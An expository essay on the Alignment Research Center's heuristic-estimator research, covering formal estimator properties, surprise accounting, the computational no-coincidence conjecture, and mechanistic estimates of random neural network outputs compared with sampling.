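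*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

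The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of an explicitly written number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it. |
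| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on Y does not change the estimate. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments does not change the estimate. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The requirement about constants only means that G must estimate 2 as 2. G may still get 2 × 2 wrong until it is given an argument that computes the product. The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "no bearing" or "connects." Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they did not claim that having all six would be enough.

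### An estimator based on covariances

One candidate estimator approximates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers, when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An argument for this estimator is a list of pairs of intermediate values in the circuit. The estimator goes through the circuit gate by gate, computes the covariance of each listed pair, and assumes that all other covariances are zero. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent.

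Suppose the circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The two factors have averages 0 and 1, so without an argument the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain z₂, which gives them a covariance of 1. If the argument lists the pairs needed to track this covariance, the estimate becomes 1, which is the true average.

The estimator can fail when the list is incomplete. Let U, V and W be intermediate values with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the argument covers U with V and V with W, and both covariances are 0.9, but it omits U with W. The estimated average of (U − 2V + W)² is then

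1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

The estimate is −1.2, but a square can't be negative, so the estimator does not respect proofs, although it has the other five properties. Rounding the estimate up to 0 would break linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. Rounding would also discard the information in those terms.

A better solution is to guess the missing covariance. U and W are both closely related to V, so they are probably related to each other, and the natural guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This gives an estimate of 0.42. Guessing covariances this way takes only polynomial extra time. But the full version of the estimator also tracks relationships among three or more values, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to handle these without an exponential slowdown.

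### Sound and spurious arguments

An estimator must also reject bad arguments, but there is no definition of a bad argument. An argument can be spurious even if every statement in it is true. In Harald Cramér's model of the primes, each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The model needs corrections, because it does not account for even the fact that primes above 2 are odd. Christiano and colleagues point out that arbitrary conclusions would be possible if a correction could consist of proving any property of the primes and then treating the primes as a random set with that property.

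For example, let D be the claim that none of the 5,000 numbers after 10^100 is prime. In Cramér's model, D has a probability of less than one in a billion. Let Q be the claim that the primes up to 10,000 are the 1,229 numbers on the usual list. The primes have the property "D or Q" because Q is true. But a random set is far less likely to satisfy Q than D, so nearly all random sets with the property "D or Q" satisfy D. The rule would therefore make us almost certain of D.

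A good estimator must accept some drastic revisions. If we treat cubes as randomly placed, a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected for a and b up to a million. But it has none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument is sound, and it lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

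Christiano and colleagues propose a test that uses estimates mathematicians would be very surprised to see revised, such as the number of twin primes below 2^256. Someone must be able to translate the informal argument for the estimate into a formal one. Once the estimator has the formal argument, its output must stay close to that estimate no matter what other arguments anyone adds. An estimator could pass the test on any fixed set of examples by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues also planned to keep a large private set for testing.

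The definition of an estimator also includes programs that Christiano and colleagues would like to exclude. For example, a program that runs f on random inputs and reports the average qualifies, although the average doesn't explain why f returns 1. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude this program, because it could choose its inputs with a fixed function whose outputs only look random. Christiano and colleagues want "deductive" estimators, which derive their estimates from the structure of f, but they have no formal definition of "deductive".

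### Misleading selections of true arguments

Requiring an estimate that no argument can change is demanding, because even true arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose Y = A + B + C, where each term is 1 or −1 and nothing favors either value, so the estimate of Y is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, then Y is actually −1, and the proof has moved the estimate away from the true value.

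Someone who selects arguments to mislead can do this on a much larger scale. If Y is the sum of 10,000 such terms, its true value is usually within 200 of zero, but revealing only the positive terms can raise the estimate to about 5,000.

Letting an opponent respond doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Y is the sum of 9,000 terms, of which 3,000 are 2 and 6,000 are −1, so Y is 0. The two sides take turns, one revealing a 2 and the other a −1. Each exchange raises the estimate by 1, so it reaches 3,000 after 3,000 exchanges. It returns to 0 only once the opponent has revealed every remaining term. Christiano and colleagues give an infinite version, in which the estimate grows without limit even though the true sum is finite.

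The same thing can happen with ordinary mathematical arguments. Their heuristic estimate for a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ starts with a 2.8% chance that any solution in positive whole numbers exists. Four corrections follow:

| Correction | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Checking one small case finds no solution | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions, so solutions come in clusters | 1.4% |
| The values of a⁴ + b⁴ and of c⁴ are both more common at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
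| Fourth powers leave only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Someone could arrive at 1.4% by presenting only the corrections that lower the estimate, or at about 4.4% by presenting only those that raise it. All four corrections are valid, and Fermat proved that there are no solutions.

For a pass rate, a misleading selection of individual inputs does little harm, since each input contributes only 1/2^n to the total. A misleading selection of correlations between parts of a circuit could matter much more. To correct for this, the estimator would need to know how the arguments were chosen, but it receives only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues thought the severe cases were limited to badly behaved quantities, such as sums that converge only because positive and negative terms cancel. They said that if selection caused similar problems for arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole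 project into question.

### The argument through φ

Christiano's two-step argument is easy to write in this form. Let Y be the pass rate of f. The argument π₁ supports an estimate of 0.1 for P(φ), the frequency of φ. The argument π₂ is a proof that f returns 1 on every input with φ, which means that Y − P(φ) can't be negative. By linearity and respect for proofs,

G(Y | π₁, π₂) ≥ G(P(φ) | π₁, π₂) = 0.1.

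The equality assumes that π₂ doesn't change the estimate of P(φ), but linearity and respect for proofs don't guarantee this. Suppose f compares two 300-bit numbers, so its default pass rate is 1 in 2^300. Since φ can't be more common than passing, an estimator could satisfy the inequality by keeping the default for f and lowering its estimate of P(φ) to 1 in 2^300. The sensible response is to raise the estimate of Y instead, because the default was only a presumption and π₁ is an argument, but this depends on the informal requirements.

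If inputs without φ pass at some default rate d, the full estimate is 0.1 + 0.9d. For the Fermat test, d is negligible, so nearly all of the estimate comes from φ.

Neither argument requires testing φ on an input. G needs a formal definition of φ, but the definition doesn't have to provide a fast test. For the Fermat test, π₁ is the argument for the density of primes and π₂ is Fermat's little theorem. Both work with the definition "n is greater than 1 and has no divisors except 1 and itself," which provides no fast test. A fast test could add arguments that each give the result for one input, but these would barely affect an average over 2^n inputs. An argument about the pass rate can therefore use an untestable property and still meet the same standard as any other.

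### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The original six properties leave a lot unspecified, so in 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors. The idea comes from probability theory, where someone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

One version of this requirement is called iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and let Π′ be a part of it. Then

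G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, the estimate after the first digit is 90.5. At that point, G's estimate of what it will return after seeing the second digit should also be 90.5, even though the second digit will lower the estimate to 90. A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that G's estimate of another quantity should not help predict G's error in estimating Y, if that estimate uses only arguments in Π. If it did help, adding some multiple of it to the estimate of Y would improve the estimate of Y.

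An estimator could satisfy these requirements by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate as a special case, without being any better at ordinary questions. The requirements are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences are about expressions that contain the code of G and don't directly determine what G should return for a simple circuit.

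Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over many problems. Choose a distribution of problems and a quantity X that is easy to compute for each one. An estimator is accurate with respect to X if

average of (Y − estimate of Y) × X = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, but its error is 2c₁, so it is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate removes the error. In harder problems, Y is infeasible to compute, and the estimator has to combine several quantities that each give partial information about Y.

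#### Products of normal variables

One test problem was to estimate the average product of jointly normal variables with mean 0, given their covariances. For four variables the answer is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For twenty variables, there are 654,729,075 terms.

Some parts of this sum are quick to compute. If we divide twenty variables into five blocks of four and allow pairs only within a block, 243 terms remain, and their sum is the product of five sums with three terms each. A different choice of blocks gives a different partial sum. An estimator should be able to use both, but the weight each sum should get depends on how many terms they share, which can be very hard to count.

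Christiano and colleagues prove that computing an accurate weighted combination is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They conjecture that every other accurate estimator is infeasible too. Approximately accurate estimates are possible under some conditions, but the general case remains open.

#### The permanent of a matrix

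The other test problem was the permanent, which is the determinant without the minus signs. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Large permanents are infeasible to compute, but there are simple estimates based on the sums of the rows, the sums of the columns, or the sum of the whole table. For the two-by-two table, these are

(a + b)(c + d)/2, (a + c)(b + d)/2 and (a + b + c + d)²/8.

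Linear regression easily finds an accurate combination here. If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weights are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. But the negative weight can lead to absurd results. For example, a table with 10 in the top left corner and 0.1 everywhere else has a permanent of 1.01. The row and column estimates both match this exactly, but the combination gives about −3.7, even though a table of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent.

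A natural alternative is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the estimate from the whole table. This never gives a negative result for positive entries, but it isn't accurate with respect to the three estimates. Requiring accuracy would therefore rule out a reasonable estimator in favor of one that fails a basic check. Because of this and the hardness result, Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to formalize unpredictable errors. They left open whether a better way exists.

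### Surprise accounting

Even a perfect estimator would not measure how well an argument explains its conclusion. If a circuit returns 1 on every input, we can prove this by trying all 2^n inputs, but the proof only replaces one coincidence with 2^n smaller ones. ARC's method for comparing explanations, called surprise accounting, uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

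Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event has 10. The surprise of an explanation depends on how often it "just works out" for no apparent reason, or on how many free parameters it has. The total resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models with different numbers of parameters.

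ARC applies this to the circuit with eight inputs whose two halves are opposites, so that it always returns 1. Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 input combinations is like a coin flip that came up 1, at one bit each, for a total of 256 bits.

| Structure noticed so far | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
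| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total and removes just over 15, so it barely helps by itself, but the next step depends on it. ARC built the bottom half by copying and negating a random top half, so there is probably nothing more to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For example, when a neural network has simply memorized facts, the best explanation might be a lookup table.

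### The Fermat test in bits

We can do the same calculation for the Fermat test, using 1,000 random numbers n near 2^100, each with a random base a. If the remainder of a^n on division by n were a random number, it would equal a about once in 2^100 attempts, so each pass would be a surprise of 100 bits. About one in 69 of these numbers is prime, so we should see about 14 passes, for a total of about 1,400 bits.

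With the prime explanation, each n has about a 1 in 69 chance of passing. A pass then costs 6.1 bits and a failure 0.021 bits:

14 × 6.1 + 986 × 0.021 ≈ 106 bits.

The number of primes varies from sample to sample, and the average surprise is about 109 bits. Some surprise remains because the density of primes gives only the overall rate, not which numbers pass.

The explanation therefore saves about 1,300 bits, but we also have to subtract a penalty for the explanation itself. In an early formula by Christiano and colleagues, which they considered too crude, the penalty is the full length of the argument. 1,300 bits is about 160 characters of text, so a written proof of the prime number theorem would use far more bits than it saved. With a million numbers, the saving would be 1.3 million bits, which could exceed the length of a reasonable proof. ARC's version penalizes coincidences instead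 of length. A proof might contain very few, since each step follows from earlier ones, but ARC gives no general rule for counting them.

It is also unclear how to treat computation. Primes of this size are all odd, and if the explanation includes this fact, the remaining surprise falls to about 92 bits, because we only need to know which of the roughly 500 odd numbers pass. A fast primality test would predict nearly every result. But if computed results add nothing to the surprise, we could run the Fermat test itself and have no surprise left, even though we would have explained nothing.

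If computation counts toward the total, finding out which numbers are prime adds the same 106 bits as finding out which ones pass. ARC's circuit suggests that it does count, since checking all 256 inputs there is no better than having no explanation. A fast test for φ would then leave the total unchanged, and surprise accounting would rate testable and untestable properties equally. But looking at the last digit of n is also a computation, and ARC doesn't specify when computation starts to count.

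### Whether this makes "no similarly simple argument" precise

We could use surprise accounting to define the third condition, calling φ indispensable if every argument that leaves it out has a total surprise at least k bits higher, for some k chosen in advance. Treating remainders as random would then not count as an alternative to the prime explanation, because it leaves about 1,300 more bits of surprise.

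A more serious rival is the claim that f passes one time in 69, with no mention of primes. This claim has one free parameter, which adds about 5 bits under the Bayesian information criterion when fitted to 1,000 observations, so the total is about 111 bits. The prime explanation might well take more bits once we include the theorems.

One can reply that a bare rate is not an argument, because it isn't derived from anything about f. The same issue arises with ARC's circuit, where "it always returns 1" would take only a few bits to state and leave no surprise. To exclude such claims, we have to restrict the comparison to deductive arguments, but nobody has defined what counts as one. Surprise accounting therefore can't replace a formal standard for which arguments an estimator should accept.

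The calculation also doesn't determine what counts as leaving φ out. Replacing primality with the property of passing for every base leaves the remaining surprise the same, because 1,000 random numbers of this size almost certainly include no Carmichael numbers.

The product of two biased primes leads to another tie. The pass rate is 0.82, and φ, the property that both primes are 1 mod 4, has probability 0.81. An argument that uses only φ and treats the other inputs as coin flips gives an estimate of 0.81 + 0.19/2 = 0.905, which leaves about 729 bits of surprise over 1,000 inputs. Adding the case where both primes are 3 mod 4, and showing that no other inputs pass, corrects the estimate to 0.82 and lowers the surprise to 680 bits. Scoring the primes separately gives the same two figures. Only the surprise of the explanations could decide between the last two arguments, and there is no general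 rule for that part.

One good rival argument would refute the claim that φ is indispensable, but proving the claim, even with a complete measure, would require ruling out every rival, which means proving that structure is absent.

### Vaintrob's criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, doubted that a single standard for such arguments exists. As he understood it, ARC wanted one formal language that combines statistical reasoning, including the presumption of independence, with logical deduction. He thought the two kinds of reasoning were entirely separate and that examples like the twin primes only happened to involve both. He made an analogy to the colors of cats, which also follow statistical patterns, but that doesn't imply an overarching theory of statistics and cats.

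The argument through φ gives this objection some support. A proof checker can verify π₂, and number theorists can assess π₁ by their usual standards. Combining π₁ and π₂ takes only simple arithmetic, so we don't need a general estimator. But the two kinds of reasoning are harder to separate in ARC's circuit. The conclusion we draw from the NOT gates depends on presuming that the AND and OR gates are random, and it changes once someone notices the pattern in those gates. An estimator for circuits would need rules for revisions like this one.

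Vaintrob withdrew his blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had missed the importance of another idea in ARC's work, that very surprising behavior in a circuit should have a reason in its code. He accepted that if something like this is true, a theory of such reasons would have to include both proofs and statistical models. Suppose part of a circuit checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about primes, and the circuit returns 0 as long as they hold. Explaining why it always returns 0 requires knowing that the hypothesis is true for those cases. If another part scrambles its input into 100 bits, the best explanation of why these are almost never all zeros is that a random 100-bit string has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of being all zeros.

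He kept several of his criticisms. He considered the number theory examples largely a distraction, and he thought ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that the field is productive. He also expected cryptography to remain an obstacle, because a circuit can behave in a surprising way for a reason that nobody can find, or even check, without a secret key. An estimator wouldn't help then, since it can only use the arguments that someone gives it.

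## Whether an explanation always exists, and how accurate it must be

The idea that persuaded Vaintrob, that very surprising behavior should have a reason, comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked why mathematicians are so confident of some unproved statements, such as that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the digits of π. His answer was the no-coincidence principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." If 3 made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence, so there would have to be a reason, and it would be strange if that reason had no visible effect on the first million digits.

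The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Among the primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave a remainder of 1, and in a certain sense this imbalance persists among larger primes. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle also allows for coincidences. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, considers statements that take ten bits to specify and have a 1% chance of being true. Ten bits can specify 1,024 statements, so about ten should be true by chance, and the principle doesn't imply that there is a reason for each of them. It implies a reason only if such coincidences happen much more often than this.

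For ARC, the surprising fact is that a trained neural network does far better at its task than one with random weights. If the principle extends to computations, something in the network's structure explains this, though perhaps not in a form a person could understand.

### A formal version for circuits

Eric Neyman proposed a formal version of the principle in 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns a reversible circuit C, which has 3n input bits and 3n output bits and sends different inputs to different outputs. Neyman suggests building a random one from n² layers of n gates each. Every gate transforms three bits using a rule chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible rules for three bits, and random wiring mixes the bits between layers.

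The unlikely property, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

1. For every circuit C with the property, some π makes V accept, and the length of this π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
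2. For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

(As with heuristic estimators, π stands for an argument here and has nothing to do with the number.)

To see how unlikely the property is, let n be 20. The circuit then has 60 input bits, and 2^40 of its inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit acts like a random rearrangement of the 60-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 2^20 chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we should expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none is about e^(−2^20), or roughly 1 in 2^1,500,000.

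Writing down one of these circuits takes at most about 230,000 bits, so there are no more than 2^230,000 of them. Luck alone shouldn't give even one of them the property. Yet some circuits have it. For example, a circuit made of 60 NOT gates side by side flips every bit, so it turns the zeros at the end into ones. Anyone who sees this structure understands why the circuit has the property. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that V can be shown with a short string.

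Two earlier versions of the conjecture didn't work. In the first, the circuit had a single output bit, and the supposedly surprising property was that it always returned 1. V could check this by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so it needed no explanation. The property also wasn't surprising, because ordinary deep random circuits mostly give the same output on every input. In the second version, the circuit had 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property was that it never output all zeros. Sampling can't settle this when n is large, but ordinary random circuits were still too predictable. Reversible circuits avoid this problem because they never send two inputs to the same output.

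### Checking an explanation without testing an input

V receives a circuit and some advice π, but no input x. It checks the explanation as a whole, as a proof checker does, which is a different task from testing φ on one input. The conjecture could therefore be true even if some function meets all four of Christiano's conditions. The conjecture also doesn't require that anyone can find π. In the case that worried Vaintrob, where the reason for a circuit's behavior depends on a secret key, π can contain the key.

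Without the 1% allowance for error, π would have to amount to a proof that the circuit has property P. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary circuit D ever returns 1. Given D, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless D returns 1 on x. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when D returns 1 on x, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never returns 1. If every circuit with property P had a short, checkable proof that it does, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Neyman describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP.

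Some errors are unavoidable. If a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the rest, only the last 2n bits matter. There are 2^n relevant inputs, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits therefore shows that the property would be unsurprising in this circuit. V must accept the 37% of such circuits that have the property, and it may be unable to reject the other 63%.

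*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* applies the 99% only to random circuits that lack the property. Hilton considers this version equivalent as long as almost no random circuits have the property, and he would abandon the conjecture if that turned out to be wrong. The paper also proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself. But the allowed error rate cannot shrink indefinitely, because there are only finitely many circuits of each size. A rate below one over their number would mean no errors at all, which would imply that NP equals coNP.

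If the conjecture is true, Neyman thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It could also be true for an uninteresting reason, if the advice that V accepts doesn't describe any structure. If the conjecture is false, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained and change its research direction.

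### A version for wide neural networks

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) adapts the conjecture to networks with random weights. The adaptation requires networks that behave like random functions, and many networks don't.

Each neuron takes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose we feed two unrelated inputs into a wide network of this kind. A neuron's output after ReLU is never negative and averages about 0.4 for either input, so the two sets of outputs are correlated. The correlation is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. A deep network of this kind therefore gives similar outputs for nearly all inputs.

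If we subtract the average output, 0.4, from every ReLU output, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and related inputs usually become less related with each layer. Tanh, which is symmetric around zero, has the same effect. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs of very wide networks become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Their theorem relies on an approximation that drops small terms. The remaining dependence shrinks only polynomially with the size of the network, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

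Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is about tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. The requirements for V are the same as before. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

The property must be adjusted because it isn't rare. If the signs of the outputs behave like coin flips, each of the 2^n inputs has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving only negative outputs, so about 37% of random networks have the property. V would have to accept all of these while accepting no more than 1% of networks. One solution is to change the property to say that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative. We would then expect 2^(n/2) such inputs in a random network, and the probability of having none would be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

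### Matching the accuracy of sampling

These conjectures are about yes-or-no properties. For a pass rate, we also need to know how accurate an explanation should make our estimate. In 2025 ARC adopted the matching sampling principle as its standard, under which a mechanistic estimate should be able to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute.

Let M be a kind of network or other function, with parameters θ. An estimator G receives θ, a tolerance ε and an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most

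ε² × the variance of the network's output.

This is the average squared error of sampling 1/ε² random inputs. If the pass rate is near one half and ε is 0.01, G may use the equivalent of 10,000 runs, and its estimate should typically be within half a percentage point of the true rate.

G must also be mechanistic, a requirement that still has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is that the estimator must not assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, whether in the network's final output or in any part of the network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general.

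This first statement has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are usually too many contexts for π to list all the answers. The error only has to be small on average over c, because some contexts might encode a complicated program for the network to run, and an explanation written in advance couldn't cover every such program.

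ARC's example of a circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why this might be possible. The circuit returns 1 for 49% of inputs, while a simple argument predicts 50%. The difference may arise because parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, with no further explanation. π then includes the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator finds the rate by trying all 1,024 combinations.

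If the estimator has time for only 512 runs, it can try half of the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. This is not much better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains when a network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

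Unlike V, the estimator doesn't have to check its advice. Suppose someone searches through many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. No structure explains the high average, so π can only contain the claim that the network was selected for it, and the estimator has to accept this claim without checking it. ARC allows unverified advice because, in the version it hopes to use, a known procedure produces the advice during training, and the accuracy guarantee covers that procedure too. If the estimator had to verify the advice, ARC would multiply its time limit by the length of θ, which would be impractical for large models.

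### Random multilayer perceptrons

ARC began with problems that need no advice because everything in them is random. These included estimating the permanent of a random table of 1s and −1s, and estimating how often a random vector falls on the correct side of each of many random planes. The most developed result, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), concerns estimating the average output of a given multilayer perceptron with random weights when its inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

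With a single hidden layer, we can calculate the network's average output exactly. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two inputs. Its weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. To get the network's average output, we do this for every neuron, multiply by the output weights and add up the results, without running the network on any input.

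In the second hidden layer, each neuron adds up ReLU outputs, which are correlated and not normally distributed. Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulant propagation, the full version of Christiano and colleagues' covariance-based estimator. A distribution's first-order cumulants are its averages, its second-order cumulants are its variances and covariances, and its higher-order cumulants measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses each layer's cumulants to approximate those of the next, up to some maximum order K. For random networks of fixed depth, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows.

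This works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so dropping the higher-order terms adds little error. But some terms involve the same neuron several times, and these don't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues had to treat these terms separately. When they stopped doing so, the error no longer fell with width.

To reach a typical squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, and an ε² no larger than about 1/n².

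They also measured the gains on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, sampling needed around 1,000 times as much compute as the method for the same accuracy, and with four it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4, although the theory predicts it would do better than sampling again on wider networks.

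These comparisons count arithmetic operations and leave out repeated calculations that better code could avoid. The current code does less well on running time, because most of that time goes to steps that make up only a small part of the operation count.

The method is especially good at estimating small probabilities. In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a check of whether a number exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event, and guessing zero would be more accurate on average than sampling. The method still outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of almost 1 in 57 million.

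In these networks, the presumption of independence is nearly correct from the start, so π can be empty. The results therefore show that a mechanistic estimate can compete with sampling when there is no learned structure to explain. Training introduces such structure. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random. For networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution. In that approach, π supplies coefficients that describe what the trained layer computes.

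### The number of prime factors

An estimator can also start from a presumption about a fixed function, one with no randomly drawn weights. ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion.

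Nobody knows a fast way to find λ(i) for a very large i without factoring it. Having an even number of prime factors is therefore much like the property φ in Christiano's conditions, although numbers below 2^30 are small enough to factor easily. We can still estimate the average of λ(i) without factoring anything, and the estimate is zero if there is no reason for an even number of factors to be more common than an odd number.

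Now suppose we calculate λ for m of the numbers. Sampling gives the estimate

(1/m) × the sum of the m values,

whereas the mechanistic estimate is

(1/2^30) × the sum of the m values.

If we check 100 numbers and get 1 for 60 of them and −1 for the other 40, the sum is 20. Sampling would estimate the average as 0.2. The mechanistic estimate is only 0.00000002, because it includes the 100 values we checked without changing our expectations for the rest. This is true even if we picked the 100 numbers at random. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to decide what to examine, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from the result.

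If the values behave like independent coin flips, the true average is typically within about 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, of zero. The mechanistic estimate, our initial guess of zero, is then about as accurate as a sample of a billion numbers, and much more accurate than a sample of 100, which has a typical error of 0.1.

Mathematicians have proved that the average of λ(i) approaches zero as the range grows. The independence assumption is more doubtful. The Riemann hypothesis would imply that the sum of the values stays about as small as a sum of coin flips, but this is weaker than full independence. The values are not literally independent, since doubling a number adds one prime factor and so λ(2i) = −λ(i). An estimator given this fact as advice could calculate λ(2i) from λ(i), and the two would cancel in the sum. In this case the correction leaves the estimate close to zero.

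But the presumption could have been badly wrong. If 60% of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, a few hundred samples would reveal it, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone supplied a reason for the imbalance. ARC can't promise that the first presumption is always right, but it claims, by the no-coincidence principle, that whenever such a presumption fails, some argument corrects it.

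### Estimators with a budget

In 2026 Christiano described a form of estimator that separates structure from luck more explicitly. The original estimator G(X | π) took a quantity X and arguments chosen for that quantity. The new version is a family G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of compute available. If X comes from a structured object, such as a trained network, π describes the structure. π can be empty if X comes from a random process, and G_m should still be accurate, as it is for random networks.

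One explanation now has to work for many questions. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes that a single explanation π of about a trillion parameters will let G_m answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need about as many extra bits of advice as it takes to state the question.

The estimator uses its budget m to compute what π leaves out. In the circuit that depends on only ten of its input bits, π identifies those bits, and the estimator tries their 1,024 combinations. For the Liouville function, the estimator factors particular numbers. Christiano notes in the discussion beneath *Returning to ARC* that a model's behavior contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which no explanation of reasonable length could include. The estimator can capture more of this detail with a larger budget.

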